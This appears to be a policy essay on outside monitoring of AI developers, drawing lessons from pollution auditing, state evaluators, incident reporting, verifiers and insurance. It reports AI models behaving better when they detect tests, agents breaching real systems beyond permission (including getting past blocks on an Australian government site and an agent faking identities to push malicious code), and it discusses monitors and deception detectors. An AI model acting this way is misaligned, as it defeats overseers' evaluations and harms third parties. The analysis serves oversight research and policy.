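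Models can also behave worse when they recognise a test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study that OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published on November 3. They tested whether six models respected warnings and compared the results with similar situations in real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. Every model respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

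The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain part of this result. A model succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because it took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models are a small sample.

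The closest parallel to Volkswagen comes from an experiment by a pseudonymous researcher, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task designed to tempt models to cheat. When the researcher added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice called the findings "very tentative".

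#### Why a road test is harder for AI

Volkswagen used software to detect tests, but a model may learn to recognise them without anyone intending it. The equivalent of a road test is to study how a model behaves in real use, which is harder for outsiders because developers hold most of the records. OpenAI could compare its test with real use because it had both sets of records. An outsider with only the test results would have concluded that the models were less careful than they were.

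The error can also be large in the other direction. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. It suspects a test in 70% of an auditor's trials, but in only 10% of real conversations. The auditor will measure a failure rate of 0.30 × 5% = 1.5%, while the rate in real use is 0.90 × 5% = 4.5%. An auditor who knew how often the model suspected a test could correct the result, but the model's written reasoning reveals only some of those cases.

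Access to a model's internals could help monitors check whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. In an experiment described in an Anthropic system card, and quoted in the forum thread *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the company suppressed a model's internal signal of evaluation awareness. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved moderately more. Most outside monitors lack the access to repeat this experiment. An evaluator can also refuse to give a verdict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that one declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

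This difference from pollution is likely to last. More capable models detect inconsistencies that earlier ones missed, so a newer model may identify a test as artificial when its predecessor did not. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that actively search for failures. Outsiders who can only run tests cannot compare their results with evidence from these other sources.

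### People who never learn that they were harmed

People who live near a factory may see its smoke or smell its chemicals, but a job applicant whom a program ranks unfairly sees only a rejection. According to Just Security, almost 65% of Americans do not recognise when they are using AI.

Even people who know that software assessed them may be unable to tell whether it treated them fairly. Suppose a tool invites 20% of men and 16% of equally qualified women to interviews. It rejects 84 out of every 100 women, but at the men's rate it would still have rejected 80. Four of the women missed an interview because of the bias, and none of the 84 can tell from her own rejection whether she was one of them.

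Many pollutants are just as hard for their victims to notice. Most people could not have known that their drinking water contained PFAS. Even people who notice pollution often cannot identify its source, as the public's complaints in China showed. But environmental regulators can measure pollution directly, so they do not have to wait for victims to work out what harmed them.

Measurement can help with AI too. An auditor who submits thousands of matched applications can find a four-point gap that no applicant could see. Telling applicants about the software is less likely to be enough. New York City's hiring law requires such notices but has produced almost no complaints. The comparison with pollution holds up fairly well here, because in both fields harm that people cannot see is a reason to use systematic monitors.

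### Findings that are dangerous to publish

An outside monitor could help someone do harm by publishing a prompt that makes a model explain how to produce a biological weapon, whereas publishing a sulphur dioxide reading seldom carries that risk. Criminals might learn which model to try even from a general statement that it has this ability.

Publishing most findings about AI poses little risk to the public. People can safely learn that a hiring tool is biased or that a chatbot flatters people with delusions. Companies may also exaggerate the danger of publication to protect themselves. DuPont's secrecy about PFAS protected its business while the public kept using the chemicals.

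When a finding really is dangerous, an evaluator can often publish how often a safeguard failed and give the method only to the developer and officials. Evaluators can also announce in advance what they expect to publish, which makes it easier for readers to notice if something is missing. Transluce, for example, did this before it had completed its assessment at OpenAI.

Keeping the details private may reduce the pressure on officials to act. In the Chinese experiment, private complaints reduced violations much less than public ones did. A law could partly compensate by giving officials a deadline to respond to confidential reports. Only a small share of findings will still need some secrecy, but that share includes some of the most serious risks.

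### Developers' control over the model

The engineers who tested Volkswagen's cars had the cars and used their own instruments. An outsider who tests a hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers, must send every query through the developer's interface. The developer can replace the model, limit the number of queries or close the tester's account. Auditors may also rely on the developer's technology to analyse their results, as METR did when it used an OpenAI model to read the records of the Hugging Face attack.

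Anyone with enough computing power can run a fixed copy of an open-weight model, examine its internals and repeat a test years later, much as an engineer can retest a car that a customer has bought. A law could allow similar tests of hosted models by requiring developers to deposit a copy of each released version with a secure public laboratory. But each copy would be another target for thieves, and the laboratory would need expensive computers and staff who could use them.

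Access to the weights would make new tests possible. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which simple detectors that read a model's internal activity caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Under current rules, independent verifiers lack the access they would need to use such detectors. The detectors might also do worse in new situations, as Goyal and colleagues' detectors did with unfamiliar kinds of lie.

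The developer's control comes mainly from law and commercial practice, so legislation could reduce it. Less control by the developer would also ease some of the other difficulties. For example, an auditor with a fixed copy of the model would know that it had not changed during the test.

### What regulators can still borrow

Better laws and instruments could remove many obstacles to outside monitoring, such as missing records, undisclosed updates and the lack of limits for bias. Private conversations, models that recognise tests and findings that are unsafe to publish will probably remain difficult. The last two matter most for the gravest risks from frontier systems. The evidence from pollution control is therefore a better guide to overseeing hiring software or the everyday faults of chatbots than to finding a hidden objective in a model.

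Some scholars are wary of relying on a single comparison. Ellen Goodman concludes in *Critical AI* that AI law must borrow from many precedents without committing to one. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) warns of an "analogy trap", in which different comparisons produce conflicting rules. These are good reasons not to treat AI as pollution in every respect. For example, restricting a system that produces text can limit free expression, while restricting industrial chemicals does not. But regulators can borrow a rule about auditors without deciding what kind of thing AI is, and *The Digital Gorilla* accepts that policymakers often adapt existing frameworks successfully.

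The lesson about who pays auditors applies well to AI, because an auditor's financial incentives are much the same whether the subject is waste water or an AI model. Gujarat's random assignment would be harder to copy, since only a few dozen organisations evaluate AI and many specialise in particular risks. A central fund and repeat checks would be easier to copy. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the first team's tests if the developer kept the same version of the model available.

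Predictable inspections, such as the scheduled audits in Gujarat, are a weakness in both fields. AI evaluators face the added difficulty of hiding a test from the model as well as the company. They could hide tests from the company by not announcing them, and make them harder for the model to detect by basing them on anonymised records of real use. However, Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that a model may still detect inconsistencies in its tools' simulated responses.

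## Whether a regulator could do without outside allies

The strong version of the claim about allies is that no regulator could oversee AI effectively without outside monitors, so a single workable alternative would disprove it. A government could test models with its own staff, make developers report their own problems, or license private firms to check developers. Each option already exists in some form, so there is some evidence of how well it works.

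### State evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a strong example of a government testing frontier models itself. Developers let it switch off some of the filters that protect the public versions, so it can measure what a model could do for an attacker who got past the filters.

In July 2026 AISI gave AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network and let them use the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents acted against real people or organisations, which nobody had asked them to do. One agent invented several identities and used them to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

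Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%). These rates are a poor basis for comparing the models because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran. AISI published its account a week later, although the details were embarrassing. It admitted that it had not reconsidered open internet access quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, an error in the instructions had also made the task appear impossible to the agent within the rules.

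Expert government staff had made mistakes much like those at the companies they test. AISI said it intended to work with METR on an independent review, so even a capable state evaluator saw value in an outside check. AISI also paused its riskiest hacking tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most testing around the start of October, after restricting internet access and introducing live monitoring.

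AISI, like METR, depends on developers' goodwill. It receives models under voluntary agreements, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents caught in new breaches when tested*. Legislation could change that, as it has in the European Union, where the AI Act allows the AI Office to test models.

#### The American centre

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the funding of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. METR alone raised commitments of about seven times CAISI's annual funding in six months.

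CAISI's director lost his job within days of his appointment in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, according to *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). By November the centre still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. It had also been renamed, with "Super Intelligence" replacing "AI". Two former officials said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear politicians could alter or suppress its findings, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money and influence.

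Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that CAISI also works through voluntary agreements and concentrates on national security. It gives little attention to biased hiring tools and chatbots that encourage delusions.

The US government has also been secretive about testing. In August the administration finalised voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities, but an official did not immediately explain how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Semafor reported that officials had told companies the framework for these reviews would not be published. Without the framework, outsiders cannot judge what a favourable review means.

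#### Whether money and legal powers would be enough

A bigger budget and a legal right of access would solve some of these problems. The state can evidently run a demanding testing programme when the law gives it the job. In car safety, which ABC News compares with AI testing, American government researchers crash cars, publish the data and set national standards.

Recruitment would still be difficult. Hatheway reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Governments can borrow specialists from companies, but von Knebel, in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, warns that temporary help may increase an agency's dependence if its permanent staff don't learn from it. Borrowed staff may also favour a former or future employer, although some studies have found that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tough.

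CAISI got some of its expertise through a partnership with Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISI partnership* describes their first joint product, a set of 600 chemistry questions that tests how models handle requests with both peaceful and harmful uses. The partners keep the questions private so that models cannot learn them in advance. The government still needed outside knowledge, but it came from a company that supplies AI developers rather than from a group that wants rules enforced.

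Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that the US government should rely on evaluators such as METR for now because it has too few skilled people. Several departments are also competing to control AI policy, and expertise built in one may be wasted if another wins. An outside evaluator could work for whichever department wins. He also thinks placing government officials inside private companies would be too intrusive. Leicht accepts that evaluators may become too friendly with the companies that host them, so the government would still need some staff to oversee them. Most of his reasons concern the present state of the American government and would matter less in a country with a stable, well-funded institute.

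### Compulsory self-reporting

Developers hold the records of how they use their models internally, so requiring them to report problems could reveal incidents that outsiders cannot see. For example, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems without permission.

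The State of AI, a news site, reports that the earliest of these incidents was in April and that two of the three organisations had not noticed. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, counts six affected runs, or about one in every 23,500. An outsider who could only send questions to Claude could not have found these runs.

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the incidents to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that runs tests for it. The test environment was still connected to the internet, although the models had been told it was not. The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). The oldest, Opus 4.7, continued anyway. Mythos 5 concluded the systems were real but then decided it was in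 a simulation. The newest, an internal research model, stopped.

OpenAI later disclosed that a similar error at Irregular had let OpenAI's models reach the internet. Outside testing companies can therefore create risks as well as detect them, and a mistake at one testing company can affect several developers.

#### What a company does not know

A company can report only the incidents it discovers, and OpenAI took at least a week to notice the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, but they missed a set in which models had internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found this incident itself, but might not have done so without having to prepare the files for an outsider.

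A reporting law could require companies to keep complete logs and search them regularly, but someone would still have to check that they did. Von Knebel cites Boeing as a warning. Boeing lobbied for the right to certify some of its own work, and he says self-certification contributed to the 737 MAX disasters because serious safety problems went undetected.

#### When a company would report

A company that knows about an incident may also prefer to hide it. Let *C* be the cost of reporting it, including lawsuits and lost customers. If the company hides the incident, there is a probability *q* that someone else will reveal it. The company then pays *C* anyway, plus an extra penalty *F* for hiding it. A company that cares only about money will report if

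*C* < *q*(*C* + *F*), or *q* > *C*/(*C* + *F*).

Suppose *C* is $5 million and the penalty *F* is $45 million. The company will report only if it thinks the chance of exposure, *q*, is above 10%. Raising the penalty to $495 million would lower that threshold to 1%. Large penalties can therefore make up for weak detection to some extent, but they have no effect if exposure is practically impossible. Whistleblowers, journalists and evaluators all raise *q*, but government inspectors with a right to search the logs would too. The calculation does not by itself show that a regulator needs outside allies.

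#### Which incidents to report

California's SB 53 defined critical incidents so narrowly that the Hugging Face breach did not have to be reported. In October 2026, three US agencies published a broader definition as part of ten recommended practices. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that a "control incident" occurs when AI agents take significant actions without instructions and compromise their operator's rules or safeguards. The definition excludes actions an attacker tricked the agent into taking. A separate category covers near-misses.

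A law that used this definition could have covered both the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's incidents. For now, developers need not share this information with CAISI or the National Security Agency, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies also recommend that companies have independent external auditors assess their controls and detection systems.

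Some incidents may never appear in a developer's reports because they happen when customers use an AI agent for ordinary tasks. On August 10, 2026, Australia's ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The harm was minor. The Australian government's cybersecurity agency published a warning about the case the next day, in response to the journalist's report (ASD, 2026).

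### Licensed verifiers and insurers

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments create a market for private regulators. The government decides what result it wants, such as hiring software that does not discriminate. It then licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve this result, and requires companies to buy the services of one of them. The regulators compete to develop better ways of checking. Clark worked at Anthropic and Hadfield listed OpenAI among her affiliations, so both had ties to companies that such a system would regulate.

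Under this system, elected officials would still make the political choices, and people with technical skills would do the testing. Hadfield and Freedman argue in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that only a government can set rules for everyone, decide who is liable for harm, and grant or withdraw licences. They expect developers to want verification because it would help them in court and might reduce their insurance premiums. An Ohio bill would have courts presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side showed otherwise.

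Connecticut has already adopted a version of the idea by creating a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers. California did not pass its proposal, SB 813, in 2025, but Leicht reports that the state adopted the verifier approach in September 2026.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay the verifiers, which would give verifiers a reason to be lenient. The Gujarat experiment supports this concern, since auditors whom the factories chose and paid left most violations out of their reports. The government could threaten to withdraw a lenient verifier's licence, but it would first have to discover the leniency by repeating some of the tests or hearing about it from someone else.

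The threat of closure would also be weak if there were few verifiers. Von Knebel describes how American financial regulators set high barriers for new credit rating agencies. A few established agencies dominated the market, which he says contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. Few organisations can test frontier models, so a government might hesitate to close one.

#### Insurance instead of verification

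AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk must pay the resulting claims, so it has a financial reason to judge the risk accurately.

Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected loss is $20 million, so an insurer would charge at least that much. If a safeguard would halve the risk and lower the premium by $10 million, the developer would gain by installing it for less than that.

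This works less well for very large disasters. Suppose the policy pays at most $1 billion, and a different safeguard would reduce the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.1% to 0.05%. It would prevent $50 million in expected damage a year but reduce the insurer's expected payments by only $0.5 million. Neither the insurer nor the developer would have much financial reason to pay for it.

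Hadfield and Freedman add that insurers cannot price AI risk until the law makes clear who is liable. A compulsory scheme could settle that, but insurers would still know little about rare events. They would also have little reason to care about harm that leads to no claims, such as discrimination that a job applicant never discovers.

Verifiers and insurers would be private bodies that belong to neither the developer nor the state. If they examine AI systems and report what they find, they are outside monitors. A regulator that relied on them would still have outside allies, although it would license or regulate them and might need fewer others.

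### Who discovered the incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show who noticed when AI agents reached real systems without permission. According to the AI Incident Database, in June an OpenAI agent researching spending on medicines got past repeated blocks and entered non-public areas of an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Officials said the agent had read non-public files and written files to an internal server, but they knew of no access to personal Medicare information. OpenAI notified the Australian government, which suggests that the company noticed first.

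| Incident | Who first noticed | Who made it public | Delay before discovery | Part played by independent researchers or journalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Days for Hugging Face, at least a week for OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research investigated afterwards; Reuters reported OpenAI's delay |
| Australian Medicare portal, June | Apparently OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | None known in the discovery |
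| Three organisations in Anthropic's tests, from April | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic | At least three months for the earliest | None known in the discovery |
| Anthropic's fourth incident, January | Anthropic | Anthropic | About seven months | Anthropic found it while preparing files for METR |
| AISI's tests, July | AISI's security staff | AISI | Three days | None in the discovery, though a software maintainer rejected the malicious code |
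| Google's Gemini test | Unclear | The Wall Street Journal, then Google | Unclear | The newspaper reported it before Google confirmed it |

Developers, a state evaluator and a victim found these incidents, using records or systems that outsiders could not see. No independent researcher or journalist was clearly the first to detect any of them. The people running the agents and the organisations under attack seem better placed to notice this kind of problem than an evaluator who visits for a few weeks.

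Outsiders made more difference afterwards. The Wall Street Journal's report led Google to confirm its incident, and METR gave the public a far more detailed account of the Hugging Face attack than it would otherwise have had. One discovery also led to others. SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* notes that Hugging Face spotted the intrusion before OpenAI said its models were responsible. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review, and Anthropic then found its fourth incident because METR needed transcripts. If Hugging Face had not spotted the intrusion, Anthropic's incidents might have stayed hidden for much longer.

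The table has only six entries, and they are not a random sample. Lowenstein Sandler cautioned in August that two companies' disclosures within nine days did not establish a pattern across the industry. The five incidents with a known or likely discoverer would be very few even if they were a random sample. If independent monitors were the first to find 45% of all such incidents, a random sample of five would still include none that they found first about 5% of the time.

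A table of known incidents omits those that nobody detected and any that companies found and kept secret. Suppose there were 100 incidents, of which developers discovered and disclosed 10 and independent monitors discovered two. Developers would account for 83% of the 12 known cases, even though they had missed 90 incidents. The table shows who can discover such incidents, but not how many each group misses.

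### Who would check the substitutes

Someone must check each substitute, but it need not always be an outside ally. A state evaluator could answer to a public auditor with access to its files. New York State's auditors reviewed the city department that enforces the hiring law in this way, and found possible violations that the department had missed. Government inspectors could compare developers' incident reports with the developers' internal logs. They could also repeat a random share of a licensed verifier's tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

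An agency with these powers, enough specialists and a secure budget might oversee AI developers adequately without allies. No government has yet built one for frontier AI, but nuclear inspection shows that a state can place its own experts inside a dangerous industry, and no evidence shows that this would be impossible in AI. The strong reading, that a regulator cannot do without outside allies, is therefore unproven. It looks more plausible as a description of today's regulators, which lack the staff and legal access to manage alone.

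Checks by public bodies are less reliable when the government wants a problem to stay hidden. Congress asked in August why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports, but in November the centre still had not resumed. A law could require publication and protect the director from dismissal, though a hostile government could still cut the budget. An evaluator funded by private donations could continue to publish, as long as developers still gave it access.
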